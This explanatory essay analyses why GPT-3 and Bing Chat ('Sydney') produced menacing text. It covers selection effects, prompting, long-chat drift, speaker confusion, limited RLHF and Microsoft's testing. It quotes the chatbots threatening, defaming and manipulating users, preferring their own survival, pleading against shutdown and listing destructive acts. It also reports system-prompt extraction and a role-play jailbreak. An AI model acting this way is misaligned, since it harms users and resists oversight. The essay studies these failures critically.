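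Amanda Askell, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in the Daily Nous collection that GPT-3's apparent beliefs depend on the prompt. The model continues as whichever speaker the prompt introduces, so it praises science as Sarah, who likes science, and criticizes it as Bob, who thinks science is nonsense. She concluded that GPT-3 has no coherent identity or beliefs across contexts. In the same collection, the philosopher David Chalmers compared it to a chameleon that can take the shape of many different agents.

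A language model can write lines for an AI character, just as it can for a human one. Sabeti (2020), in *GPT-3*, a post on how prompts affect output quality, includes a short story that opens with a man announcing, "I'm going to kill you." Readers wouldn't take that as a threat from GPT-3, because the text is plainly a story. But when the character is an AI, readers easily mistake it for the program that wrote the text.

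Readers of the Daily Nous essays ran something close to an experiment on this. One of them gave GPT-3 a prompt saying that people on Hacker News had argued that GPT-3 was conscious, and that the model itself had written a rebuttal. The reply that Daily Nous reproduced is indignant. The speaker calls itself "a cold, calculating machine" and says it is responding only to defend its honor. The same prompt also produced other replies:

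- a list that repeats "I am a neural network" over and over;
- a courteous letter confirming that the model is sentient, thanking its creators and declining to consider them superior beings;
- a message from an AI in China that predicts crimes, was built by one "Prof. X" and claims to feel jealous of better AIs.

The four replies can't all be GPT-3's view of itself. In *Welcome to the Next Level of Bullshit* (Nautilus, 2020), published a day after the Guardian piece, the philosopher Raphaël Millière applied Harry Frankfurt's notion of bullshit to such text. Frankfurt meant talk by someone who does not care whether it is true, and the word suits these replies well.

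GPT-3 also claimed that humans were inferior when a prompt called for it. One early prompt introduced a dryly humorous essay in which an artificial intelligence doubts that humans, with their "messy biological processes", can really think. GPT-3 responded with a satire that lists humanity's mistakes, from the flat Earth to astrology, and calls the brain "the worst computer in the known universe". The person who posted the essay found it surprisingly biting and said that he had picked the best responses.

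The September 2022 interview on Terms.Law is harder to explain away, because the interviewer asked an open question about whether AI should take over the world. GPT-3 answered that it should, since AI could end war, poverty and disease. Asked about people who did not want AI to rule them, it replied that they would eventually see it was for the best, and that any who didn't could "live in their own little world". It was arguing for benevolent rule, which it said would take away nobody's freedom. Yet when asked two questions later whether GPT-3 might be the AI that takes over, the model answered that GPT-3 had no desire to do so, and also that it was self-aware.

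"Should AI take over the world?" is a leading question because it implies that both answers are reasonable. GPT-3's first answer was "yes", and the later questions assumed that position. The interviewer, a California lawyer, says he wrote only the questions. He does not say how many times he ran them or which version of GPT-3 he used, and by 2022 OpenAI was offering versions further trained to follow instructions.

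The software developer Eric Elliott made a video of an interview with GPT-3 in which a realistic synthetic face speaks the answers. The video's description in Lifeboat Foundation's *What It's Like To be a Computer* credits the company that supplied the face but does not include the prompt, so readers have even less to check than in some other interviews. The face makes it even easier to forget that there was a prompt.

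### One menacing answer in 200

GPT-3 can give different answers to the same prompt because it picks each word partly at random, so anyone who keeps asking can choose the answer that makes the best story. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022) describes a test in which GPT-3 was asked repeatedly whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with one's eyes closed. One answer was that it is safe, another that it is not, and a third that it depends on whether the person asking has a TV.

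Suppose that 2 per cent of the completions of some prompt are menacing. The figure is invented, but it will do to show the effect. A single completion is then harmless with a probability of 0.98, and two in a row are both harmless with a probability of 0.98 × 0.98. For 200 completions the figure is 0.98^200, or about 0.018. The chance of at least one menacing completion in 200 is therefore

1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 0.982,

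or about 98 per cent. On average there will be four. If 200 people each try the prompt once and only those with something shocking post the result, the public will see a few menacing answers and none of the 196 or so dull ones.

| Share of completions that are menacing | Chance of at least one in 1 try | in 8 tries | in 200 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 18% |
| 2% | 2% | 15% | 98% |
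| 10% | 10% | 57% | nearly 100% |

In the last column, a menacing quotation is almost as likely to appear when the true share is 2 per cent as when it is 10 per cent. A reader who sees only the quotation can tell that the share is above zero, but very little about how far above.

Fontanella-Khan chose passages from the Guardian's eight essays, which would have given her 80 paragraphs to choose from if each essay had about ten. If each paragraph had a 2 per cent chance of being menacing, the probability of at least one menacing paragraph would be about 80 per cent. This calculation treats the paragraphs as independent, which is not quite right, since a dark paragraph makes another in the same essay more likely, but an editor who can cut and splice still clearly has many more chances than eight.

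People who posted GPT-3's output in 2020 were often open about selecting it. According to the note above the replies on Daily Nous, users had usually run their prompts a few times and chosen the best reply. Askell described one of her examples as "admittedly cherry-picked". When a commenter put questions about consciousness to Chalmers, he ran them through GPT-3 two or three times, until it produced answers he could endorse. People chose the replies that suited what they were looking for, which made GPT-3 look sometimes wiser and sometimes more sinister than it usually was.

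The philosopher Henry Shevlin warned in the same collection that the dramatic outputs people shared were subject to "obvious selection effects". But he also reported that within minutes of first using GPT-3, in a mock interview with the late novelist Terry Pratchett, he received a plea for help from a speaker who was scared and did not want to be there. So unsettling output did not always take hundreds of attempts, at least when the prompt simulated an interview with someone who had died.

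### What selection does not excuse

Prompting and selection make the Guardian sentence poor evidence that GPT-3 wanted to destroy humanity, or even that it usually wrote such things. The AI Incident Database's editors seem to have reached a similar view. They first listed the essay as an incident (*Incident 85*) but later downgraded it to an "issue" because it did not meet their criteria.

A low rate of menacing replies is a poor defense of a product. If a company's chatbot holds a million conversations and 2 per cent of them turn menacing, 20,000 conversations contain a threat, and those users won't be comforted that the rest were pleasant. A widely used system is nearly certain to produce its rare outputs for somebody, which is also why one shocking quotation shows little about the system. In 2020, most of the people prompting GPT-3 were looking for something strange. A threat would matter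 more in a therapy service, or from a system that could act on what it wrote.

The ease of steering the model with a prompt is also a concern, because people with bad intentions write prompts too. Hinton and Wagemans cite McGuffie and Newhouse, who found that GPT-3 was significantly better than its predecessor at generating extremist texts. McGuffie and Newhouse judged that, without further safeguards, people could probably turn it into a tool for radicalization with little experimentation.

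Selection can explain why, out of 200 answers, the public saw a menacing one, but how many of the 200 are menacing depends on the prompt and on what the model learned in training. Nobody seems to have measured how often GPT-3 gave menacing answers in 2020 by asking it a neutral question about humans and AI a few hundred times and publishing every answer. Without such a count, there is no good way to tell whether the Terms.Law answer was a fluke or what most people would have got.

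## What did Bing Chat say, and what led up to each threat?

Nobody counted Bing Chat's menacing answers either, but several of its first users published their own messages along with the replies, so readers can often see what came just before a threat. The New York Times printed Kevin Roose's entire conversation, while most other cases survive as screenshots or as a reporter's summary. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, collected screenshots in the forum post *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*. He was fairly sure, though not certain, that all of them were real, because the replies shared traits, such as constant repetition, that a human forger would find hard to copy. Microsoft acknowledged that week that the chatbot sometimes answered in a "style we didn't intend".

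### The test version in India

The oldest case is the forum complaint of 23 November 2022 by a user named Deepa Gupta, described in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023). The chatbot, which went by the name Sydney, "became rude" after Gupta compared it to a robot called Sofia, presumably the Sophia of Hanson Robotics. Gupta then threatened to report the chatbot, which replied that this was "a useless action", that nobody would believe or help Gupta, and that Gupta was "irrelevant and doomed". When Gupta mentioned sharing screenshots, it called the idea futile and said Gupta was "either delusional or paranoid".

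The chatbot used "doomed" in a string of remarks about how pointless a complaint would be, and it did not say it would take any action. The word sounds like a death threat when quoted without that context.

Mollman had no way to confirm that the replies were authentic. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who writes about AI, at first suspected a hoax but then decided it wasn't one. Microsoft did not comment on Gupta's post, but it confirmed that Sydney was the code name of a chat feature it had been testing in India since late 2020.

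### The first week

Microsoft announced the new Bing on 7 February 2023, gave a small group access and put everyone else on a waiting list. The next day Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford, got the chatbot to reveal its hidden rules. Marvin von Hagen did the same a day later and posted the rules on Twitter. Ars Technica had a story about them by 10 February, according to the timeline in *Notes from Bing Chat* (Willison, 2024). From then on, the chatbot's web searches could find articles and tweets about its hidden rules.

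The quarrel about the year was unrelated. On 12 February a Reddit user asked Bing Chat where the new Avatar film was showing. In the excerpts that Willison reprinted, the chatbot answered that the film was not out yet because its release date was 16 December 2022. Asked for the date, it correctly gave 12 February 2023. When the user pointed out that December 2022 had already passed, the chatbot said the current year was 2022 and suggested that the user's phone, which showed 2023, might have a virus.

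The conversation soured at about the user's eighth message, when the user plainly told the chatbot it was wrong. It replied, "You are wasting my time and yours." A few messages later it said that the user had not been "a good user" and that it had been "a good Bing". It then threatened to end the conversation unless the user apologized, stopped arguing or started again with a better attitude, and displayed a button with a ready-made apology below the message. The user had not asked for any of this and had stayed polite, even asking how to help the chatbot believe them, so this is probably the best example among these cases of hostility that nobody was trying to produce.

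On 14 February, von Hagen asked the chatbot what it knew about him and what its honest opinion of him was. In the version that Willison reprinted, the same message also asked whether it was more important to protect its rules from him or not to harm him. The chatbot searched for his name, then for "Bing Chat", and found his tweets about the rules. It called him a potential threat and wrote, "My rules are more important than not harming you." It added that it would not harm him unless he harmed it first, and that it would report him to the authorities if he tried to hack it again. This was apparently his first message, because the reply opens with a greeting that the chatbot used only at the start of a conversation.

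In the most famous line of that reply, the chatbot picks one of two options that von Hagen had offered. But he had not suggested that he was a threat, and the chatbot described him that way more than once. TIME quotes a differently worded reply that calls him "talented, curious and adventurous" but also a potential threat. Tech Newsday's *Bing chatbot threatens user* describes an exchange shared by the philosopher Toby Ord, in which the chatbot recited von Hagen's birthday and again called him a threat. It also reports that the chatbot threatened to expose personal information that could ruin a user's reputation. Tom's Guide's *Bing ChatGPT goes off the deep end* reproduces a tweet of 15 February in which the chatbot says it would "probably" choose its own survival over the user's. The phrase "if I had to choose" suggests that somebody had asked it to choose.

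Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, had tried and failed to reproduce the reported outbursts by copying other people's prompts. He then asked the chatbot about von Hagen in neutral terms. It mentioned the tweet about its rules but said the tweet did not bother it. It described von Hagen as friendly and intelligent, and said it would not take revenge because that was against its guidelines. So finding the tweet was not enough to make it hostile. It seems to have mattered that von Hagen identified himself, asked about harm, or both.

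The chatbot talked to Thompson about revenge because he asked it to. He told it to pretend that its rules did not apply and to say how it would retaliate. It wrote several paragraphs, but they disappeared before he could save them. In a new session, he asked it to imagine an AI that was its opposite. The chatbot named this character Venom. When Thompson asked how Venom would punish Liu, the chatbot said it would use insults, false information or a hack in return. It kept adding that none of this would be nice.

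Thompson received one hostile message that, unlike the others, he had not asked for. He had called the chatbot a girl and refused to apologize. The chatbot, which kept no memory between sessions, replied that he was not a good person and that it would block him, report him to its developers and forget him.

### Two hours with Kevin Roose

Roose talked with Bing Chat for about two hours on the evening of 14 February, and the conversation ran to about 10,000 words, as he told The Ringer (2023). His newspaper published it two days later. The chatbot's talk of power and destruction and its declaration of love all come from this conversation, but they came about in different ways.

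Roose's conversation with the chatbot started mildly. In his column, which the NZ Herald also ran, he says that he asked for its code name and operating instructions, and that it politely declined. They talked about which abilities it would like to have, and then he introduced Jung's concept of the shadow self.

The chatbot first denied having a shadow self. Pirate Wires, a newsletter that mocked Roose's column, quotes it as doubting that it had a persona, an ego or a psyche, and calling itself "just a chat mode". After Roose asked it to try to imagine one anyway, it wrote that it was tired of the rules and of the Bing team's control, and that it wanted to be free, independent, powerful, creative and alive. By Roose's own account, he had prodded it, and the reply described what a shadow self would think if the chatbot had one. The wish for power is one item in a list of things a confined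 character might want, and the chatbot didn't specify whom it wanted power over.

The blogger thezvi, in *AI #1*, went through the rest of the transcript step by step. Roose asked what the dark wishes would be, specifically. The chatbot wrote a list of destructive acts, which disappeared and gave way to a stock message saying that it did not know how to discuss the topic. He asked for the list again and was refused. He then asked what might satisfy the shadow self hypothetically, and this time the list stayed on the screen:

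- deleting the data on Bing's servers
- hacking other websites to spread malware or propaganda
- setting up fake accounts to bully and scam people
- producing fake news, reviews and products
- sabotaging other chatbots
- manipulating users into illegal, immoral or dangerous acts

When Roose pushed for more, the chatbot wrote about making people kill each other and stealing nuclear codes, and that message also disappeared.

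When Roose kept pressing, Bing Chat became hostile. It called him pushy and manipulative, told him not to pretend to be interested in it, and asked to end the conversation. He switched to friendlier questions and got it talking again. When he asked for the names of junior employees on the project, it praised an Alice Smith, a Bob Jones and a Carol Lee. Alice, Bob and Carol are the stock names in computer science examples, so these people are almost certainly invented. The chatbot's other disclosures that evening may also be invented.

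Roose then assured it he was its friend and asked for a secret it had never told anyone. It stalled for a while, then said it was Sydney and was in love with him because he was the only person who had ever listened to it. When he said he was married, it answered that he and his wife did not love each other. He said they had just had a nice Valentine's Day dinner, and it told him the dinner had been boring. According to Tom's Guide, this lasted an hour, which would be about half of the conversation.

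Roose had asked for a secret, and making that request to a "friend" on Valentine's Day arguably invited a confession of love, but he did not invite what followed. Allyn (2023), in *How Microsoft's experiment in artificial intelligence tech backfired*, recounts that Roose changed the subject and asked for help buying a rake. The chatbot gave a detailed, sensible list of things to consider, then wrote, "I just want to love you and be loved by you."

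Roose asked for the dark wishes and the destructive acts, in some cases two or three times and after the chatbot had refused. These most alarming passages of the transcript are therefore the weakest evidence of what it would say unasked. The chatbot also kept pursuing Roose when he tried to change the subject, which is stronger evidence but not a threat to humanity.

### Questions about its mistakes

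The chatbot reacted differently when several reporters asked about its errors. Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press asked on 15 February. According to his story, published by NBC DFW as *Bing's AI Chatbot Has Insulted People's Looks and Compared Them to Hitler*, the chatbot complained about earlier news coverage, denied the mistakes and threatened to expose him for spreading falsehoods. It wrote that his reporting threatened its identity and existence. When he asked it to explain itself, it compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin and claimed to have evidence linking him to a murder in the 1990s.

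Allyn adds that the belligerence began only after O'Brien asked whether Microsoft should pull the plug on the chatbot because of its inaccuracies. This was a fair question about a search engine, though a provocative one to put to a character that claims to have feelings. The conversation was long, but O'Brien found the chatbot defensive after just a handful of questions. When the Associated Press returned to the chatbot the next day, it had no record of the exchange. It called the comparison with Hitler "a very extreme and unlikely scenario", apologized in case it had happened, and asked the agency not to "cherry-pick".

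According to *Bing Unbound*, Bing Chat made the claim about webcams after a reporter for The Verge asked for inside gossip about Microsoft, and a story about spying on developers fits that request. The chatbot also told Nathan Edwards, an editor at The Verge, that it had spied on a developer, fallen in love with that person and then committed murder, which is a good reason to disbelieve the webcam claim.

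In Seth Lazar's recording, the chatbot threatened to blackmail, hack, expose and ruin him, and thezvi mentions another message in which it threatened to hunt users down and kill them. These are the most violent threats on record from that month. Lazar's case is the hardest to judge because TIME does not report what he had typed, so it is unclear whether he was asking a search question or provoking the chatbot.

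Jacob Roach's article for Digital Trends includes both sides of his conversation with Bing Chat. He first asked whether a Reddit screenshot of strange Bing output was genuine. The chatbot called it a fabrication and gave false reasons. He sent it a blog post about its mistakes, and it named the wrong author. When he asked why it could not accept correction, it declared itself perfect. They then argued about whether his name was Bing. After he said that he was frightened and would use Google instead, the chatbot responded with a tirade against Google, calling it "the opposite and the enemy of Bing".

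Then Roach asked for a search on graphics cards, and the chatbot apologized for the quarrel. It turned gloomy later, mostly in response to his questions. He asked about its name, what happiness was like for an AI, and the "punishments" it had mentioned. He asked what it would say if he recommended taking it offline, and it begged him not to. When he told it he was writing an article, it asked him not to let people think it was not human. He asked whether it was human, and it said no, but that it wanted to be. Roach wrote that he had elicited these responses, "regardless of how easy it was to do so".

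Avram Piltch of Tom's Hardware got access shortly after Roose's article appeared, when the chatbot could find a good deal of bad press about itself. Piltch asked it who had harmed it and what it wanted to do in response. It proposed suing them, or harming them in retaliation if they harmed it first, and it named Liu and von Hagen as the culprits. When he asked what it would like to do to Liu, it began an answer along the lines of "I'll make him regret it", which vanished before he could copy it. It called the Roose article a hoax and said it would like to sue Roose. Piltch had used no trick to get around the chatbot's rules, but his question assumed that somebody had harmed it and that it would want to respond.

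### Twelve statements compared

The table takes the main statement from each case and three from Roose's. It leaves out the revenge fantasies that Thompson requested.

| Date | User | What the user had just said | Length of the chat by then | Had it looked up news about itself? | Resulting statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov. 2022 | Gupta | That Gupta would report it | At least two messages | None reported | Insult: the user is "irrelevant and doomed" |
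| 12 Feb. 2023 | Reddit user | That it had the year wrong | About eight messages before the tone changed | None reported | Threat to end the chat, defending its version of the facts |
| 14 Feb. | Von Hagen | What do you think of me, and do your rules matter more than not harming me? | One message | Yes | Threat to report him and perhaps harm him, defending its rules |
| 14 Feb. | Roose | Imagine your shadow self | First half of two hours | None reported | Wish for freedom and power, on request |
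| 14 Feb. | Roose | What might satisfy it, hypothetically? | First half of two hours | None reported | List of destructive acts, on request |
| 14 Feb. | Roose | Tell me a secret | About an hour | None reported | Declaration of love, not requested |
| Mid-Feb. | Thompson | Called it a girl and would not apologize | About two hours, over several sessions | In an earlier session | Threat to block and report him, after a slight |
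| Mid-Feb. | Lazar | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Threat to blackmail, hack and ruin him |
| 15 Feb. | O'Brien | Questions about its errors and about shutting it down | A handful of questions | Unclear, but it complained of news coverage | Threat to expose him, defending its version of the facts and its existence |
| Mid-Feb. | The Verge | Asked for gossip about Microsoft | Not reported | Not reported | Claim of power: control of webcams |
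| Mid-Feb. | Roach | Why can't you accept correction? | Several messages | It had links from him to pages about itself | Claim of infallibility; later, pleas for its existence |
| About 17 Feb. | Piltch | Who has harmed you, and what will you do? | Not reported | Apparently | Threat to sue or retaliate, defending its rules |

None of the twelve is an AI-supremacist statement. Six are threats. Bing Chat made four of them, to the Reddit user, von Hagen, O'Brien and Piltch, in defense of its rules, its existence or its version of the facts. The threat to Thompson followed a personal slight, and the threat to Lazar can't be classified. The insults to Gupta and the pleas to Roach fit the same defensive pattern but contain no threats.

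Four borderline lines could be counted as AI-supremacist, but defensive threats and insults would still be more typical of Bing Chat. In Gupta's thread, it boasted of being "perfect and superior". Its remark about preferring its own survival ranks one machine above one user, and plenty of people would say the same about themselves and a stranger. It told Piltch that AIs should be able to sue people, which is a demand for equal standing. In another of Hubinger's examples, which thezvi summarizes, it repeatedly told a user that he was not sentient and not a real person. That is contemptuous, but the user had been claiming to be somebody else and to have superpowers.

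The cases in the table also differ in how much prompting they took. Microsoft blamed long sessions and also wrote, in a statement quoted in Daring Fireball's *Bing, the Most Exciting Product in Tech* (2023), that the unintended style took "a lot of prompting". That describes Roose's and Thompson's evenings well, but not the cases of von Hagen, who needed one message, O'Brien, or the Reddit user who wanted to see a film. These exceptions matter because most chats were short. The Day's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you* cites Microsoft's figure that 90 percent of conversations had fewer than 15 messages.

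As with GPT-3, users posted what shocked them, and Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told Allyn that these were "literally a handful of examples out of many, many thousands". But the record is also missing some of the worst text. Roose, Lazar, Thompson, O'Brien and Piltch all saw messages vanish within seconds, and Piltch concluded that a separate function was checking the output for references to harm. Vanished text survives only where someone was recording the screen or remembered it well, and most users who saw a message disappear probably did neither.

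### What the chatbot could have done

There is no known case in which Bing Chat carried out a threat. Daring Fireball could see no harm from the wild conversations at the time, and later accounts of these cases report none from the threats. As von Hagen had pointed out, the chatbot could do little besides search and write. Its hidden rules limited its action "to the chat box" and allowed up to three web searches per reply, and it had no means of breaking into a computer, switching on a webcam or contacting the police. It conceded to Piltch that it might have no legal standing to sue. It could end a conversation, and did so when a Washington Post reporter called it Sydney.

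An empty threat can still frighten the person who receives it, and some of what the chatbot wrote could do harm without any hacking. It accused a named journalist of involvement in a murder, and a false accusation does harm as soon as a reader believes it. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, objected to Microsoft describing the problem as one of tone. He told the Associated Press that the chatbot defamed real people and could suggest that users harm others, which he considered far more serious.

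## What caused Bing Chat's behaviour?

Microsoft first explained the behaviour publicly a little over a week after the launch, in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about what it had learned from early users. Microsoft said that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes adopted the user's tone. People inside and outside Microsoft have since added four other explanations: that the model mixed up the speakers, that it had received too little training, that Microsoft had deliberately given it a provocative personality, and that it was reading about itself on the web.

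### Long chats and borrowed tone

Both of Microsoft's reasons follow from the way a language model depends on its context, because in a long chat most of the context is the chat. If the hidden instructions run to 1,000 words, they make up more than four fifths of the context after 200 words of conversation, but only a tenth after 9,000 words, a little less than the length of Roose's conversation. Their influence can exceed their share of the text, since a model can learn in training to give its instructions special weight. But if a model has not learned this well, its replies will increasingly follow whatever makes up most of the context.

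If conversation length and mirroring of the user's tone were the main causes, hostility should be rare in the first few exchanges and should mostly follow hostility from the user. The first prediction fits the evidence poorly, because the chatbot became hostile toward von Hagen, O'Brien and the Reddit user well before the fifteenth question.

These few early threats show that a chat didn't have to be long to turn hostile. Length could still have had a strong effect, because nine conversations in ten were short. Suppose, for illustration, that 9 of 9,000 short chats turned hostile, and 10 of 1,000 long ones. Long chats would be ten times as likely to turn hostile, but nearly half of all hostile chats would still be short.

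Microsoft seems not to have relied much on the figure of 15 questions when it chose a remedy. In a second post, titled *The new Bing & Edge*, it announced a limit of five turns per session, where a turn is one question and its reply. The company may have just been cautious, or it may have seen trouble in its logs well before the fifteenth question.

The idea that the chatbot borrowed its tone from the user also explains only some of the cases. It fits Thompson, who had been needling the chatbot, but the Reddit user stayed polite. The transcript in Roose's *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023) is a good test because Roose began in a friendly tone. Within its first few replies, the chatbot complained that hackers had tricked it into revealing its rules, which was "not very nice of them". After a pleasant exchange about the Northern Lights, Roose asked what stressed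 it out. It answered that some users tried to trick or manipulate it, and that such requests made it feel "sad and angry". The question invited a complaint, but Roose's messages contained no anger for the chatbot to copy.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that the length and range of the chat might have contributed to the chatbot's behaviour. He added that he did not know why it had revealed dark desires or declared its love.

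### Losing track of the speakers

Mikhail Parakhin, who then ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, including Bing, gave a more specific account on Twitter in the weeks after the launch. He apologized to a user and blamed "a tagging issue" in long conversations. He wrote that the model was "confused who said what" and continued the pattern, so an argument would probably go on. In another tweet, he said users could cause this by writing very rude or strange things for several turns, until the model began to predict what the user would say next instead of replying.

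A chat model receives the whole conversation as one long text, with markers showing who wrote each part. In a hypothetical exchange, a chatbot says that a library closes at six, and the user replies that it closes at eight. The chatbot points to the library's website, and the user loses patience. The markers show that the chatbot writes next, and its earlier lines were mild and factual, so it is likely to apologise or offer to check again.

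Without markers showing who is speaking, the model's input is just: "It closes at six. No, it closes at eight. The website gives six. You are wrong and you are wasting my time." This reads as a quarrel between two people, and either could speak next. The angrier one might well continue, "Admit it and apologize." If the model writes that line, the software displays it as the chatbot's reply.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose that the model writes something hostile 60 per cent of the time when it continues as the angry user, and 2 per cent of the time when it continues as the chatbot. If it confuses the two in one reply out of 100, the chance of a hostile reply is

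0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.02 ≈ 0.026,

or about 2.6 per cent. If it has lost track completely and is equally likely to continue as either speaker, the chance is

0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.31,

or 31 per cent. The damage also lasts. The hostile line stays in the context as something the chatbot wrote, so even a model that recovers its bearings now has to continue as a chatbot that demands apologies.

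If Parakhin is right, some of the chatbot's lines should make more sense coming from a user, and a few do. It argued with Roach about whether his name was Bing. It also told the Reddit user "You are wasting my time and yours", which sounds more like a customer than a search engine. But in the same conversation, it got the roles right when it told him that he had not been "a good user" and that it had been "a good Bing". And von Hagen had sent only one message, so the chatbot had little conversation to get confused about.

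The other half of Parakhin's explanation is stronger because it doesn't require the model to confuse the speakers. Even a model that tells them apart will assign a high probability to a quarrel continuing. Parakhin also wrote that when people switched topics, the model tried to continue the previous conversation. This fits the chatbot's return to its declarations of love after Roose asked about a rake. According to Parakhin, detecting a change of topic would have required running a model an additional time, and Microsoft was short of computing capacity.

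It is unclear what the "tagging issue" was. It may have been an ordinary bug in which Microsoft's software attached the wrong markers. The markers may also have been right but the model gave them too little weight, which would be a gap in training, because a model learns to use them during fine-tuning.

### A hurried GPT-4

The best-known explanation based on training comes from Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who follows language models closely. In a comment under *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, Hubinger's collection of screenshots, he proposed that Sydney behaved so differently from ChatGPT because it wasn't a product of RLHF. He thought it was "a GPT-4 model developed in a hurry" that Microsoft had fine-tuned on sample dialogues, and that web searches then added unpredictable text to its context.

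Sample dialogues teach a model how good conversations go, but they contain few examples of how to respond once a conversation has gone wrong, because the people who write them mostly write good ones. When a user insists for the fifth time that the chatbot has the year wrong, the model has few relevant examples from fine-tuning and relies on its pretraining, which includes many internet arguments that escalated. In RLHF, raters judge the model's own answers, so they can mark down an insult when one appears.

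Gwern's evidence was indirect. Bing Chat repeated itself much more than models with RLHF usually did. At the launch event, Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's responsible-AI engineering for such models, described how the company had prepared this one. Gwern found nothing resembling RLHF in her description or in Parakhin's tweets. He also argued that Microsoft and OpenAI shared as little as they could with each other, so Microsoft may have received a model without the data and software that OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT.

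The omissions are weak evidence, because a launch presentation and some tweets can easily leave out a training method. The repetition is somewhat better evidence, although the hidden instructions were also repetitive and may have contributed to it.

Microsoft soon confirmed part of the hypothesis. On 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI announced GPT-4, Microsoft's Yusuf Mehdi wrote that anyone who had used the new Bing in the previous five weeks had already tried "an early version" of that model, as GeekWire reported. Before that, Gwern had wavered on this point after an anonymous source told him that Bing's model was not GPT-4.

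Later in 2023, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft early that year about moving too fast. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* summarizes this as a warning not to use GPT-4 "without further training". The newspaper's unnamed sources said OpenAI had told Microsoft that minimizing inaccurate or bizarre responses would take time. The report also suggests that Microsoft hurried because OpenAI had given it only a few weeks' notice of ChatGPT, and Microsoft employees worried that ChatGPT would draw attention away from their own product.

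According to the headline of TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI's Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)*, Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warnings. It may instead have considered them and decided a limited release was an acceptable risk.

Gwern took the Journal's story as further proof that Microsoft had skipped RLHF, and he added to his comment that it was now "confirmed" that Sydney was a GPT-4 without RLHF. The statements he collected support only the claim that Sydney was a GPT-4. Mehdi identified the model but did not describe its training, and "further training" could mean either a first round of RLHF or more of it.

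The closest thing to a first-hand statement is a tweet by Parakhin from 1 March 2023. Asked what a new switch between chat modes changed, he mentioned "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". Gwern read this to mean that Microsoft had previously used models with fine-tuning alone, but it could equally describe models that had all received both kinds of training in different amounts. The tweet shows that Microsoft was using RLHF in some form less than a month after the launch.

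The dates support Gwern's view but don't settle the matter. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about six months improving it, partly with human feedback, before releasing it in March. Hanna Wallach, a Microsoft researcher, recalled on Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* podcast that colleagues had tested an early version in the summer of 2022. That version can have had few of the later improvements. But a couple of months later she learned that "the latest version of GPT-4" was going into Bing, so OpenAI evidently supplied updates, and the February model may have had some RLHF.

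Microsoft confirmed that Bing Chat used GPT-4, but the claim that its model had received no RLHF remains an inference. The model had very probably received less RLHF than the GPT-4 that OpenAI released five weeks later.

A model could also go through RLHF and still behave badly. Gwern pointed out that if Microsoft had fine-tuned the model on sample dialogues after RLHF, the fine-tuning would probably have undone most of the effect. Gary Marcus, in an article republished by Communications of the ACM, suggested that Microsoft had applied an older model's RLHF to a newer one and that it had failed to transfer. He compared this to a DeepMind program that set records on Atari games but broke down when the paddle in one of them moved up a few pixels.

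Marcus's version needs a correction, because RLHF changes a model's own weights and nobody can transfer it to another model. But Microsoft or OpenAI could have reused the reward model, the program that scores answers during training. A reward model trained only on an older model's answers might well give high scores to new kinds of bad answers.

Marcus also relayed four possibilities from Arvind Narayanan. Microsoft might have released GPT-4 with no guardrails, found its filter too annoying for a search engine, switched the filter off to collect feedback, or relied on its written instructions to restrain the chatbot. The first is wrong if taken literally, since several users watched a filter delete messages. The last best fits Microsoft's apparent surprise.

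Hubinger considered the more worrying possibility that such failures are harder to remove from larger models. GPT-4 is some evidence against this, because the version with more training did not become known for threatening users.

### What Microsoft tested for

Too little training may explain why the chatbot could produce threats, but not why Microsoft failed to notice. Microsoft wrote in its responsible AI (RAI) document, *RAI for the new Bing April 2023* (2023), that it had adopted "state-of-the-art methods" to identify, measure and mitigate harms before the release. Wallach, who led the research on harmful content, explained how her team measured these harms.

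The team wrote question templates with gaps, such as one asking how to convince a sister that dating a certain kind of person is sinful. They filled the gaps from word lists to produce many questions, each aimed at a particular prejudice, then put the questions to the system and collected its answers. Human experts had guidelines for judging answers, and the team rewrote these guidelines for GPT-4 until its judgments agreed well enough with the experts'. GPT-4 could then grade answers in large numbers.

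A test like this detects a chatbot that helps a prejudiced user, but is unlikely to detect one that turns hostile towards a user who wants to see a film. Wallach's examples may not cover everything her team measured, and she did mention that conversations with several turns posed a difficulty. But Parakhin's tweets give a similar impression. He wrote that the team had concentrated on accuracy, responsible-AI issues and security, that most people used only one to three turns, and that the team had only recently discovered the drift in long conversations.

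Microsoft had also set the model up to attack itself and expose weaknesses. Parakhin found it less creative than real users and "very nice by default", which is a drawback in adversarial testing.

Scott told Roose that such problems "would be impossible to discover in the lab", but it is hard to believe that this was true of all of them. Gupta had run into the problem in ordinary conversation with the chatbot, and a few employees told to argue with it about the date might have found it too. Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*, forgave executives for overlooking a few forum posts, but thought that after Tay they should have known how chatbots react to provocation.

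### Did the testers complain?

Microsoft also had a long trial abroad to learn from. On 19 February 2023, Parakhin tweeted that Sydney had been running "in several markets for a year with no one complaining", and that there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type". When asked which markets, he said they were mostly India and Indonesia.

A user named Gupta complained about the chatbot on Microsoft's forum in November 2022. Willison's *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* notes that the chatbot's replies in that thread showed the same arguing and gaslighting that users met the following February. Matsakis quotes another user who wrote that the bot "either needs to be removed or fixed completely". The customer service representative who answered did not seem to know what the posts were about and asked whether this was a Bing issue. Parakhin later acknowledged that his team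 had apparently missed some cases.

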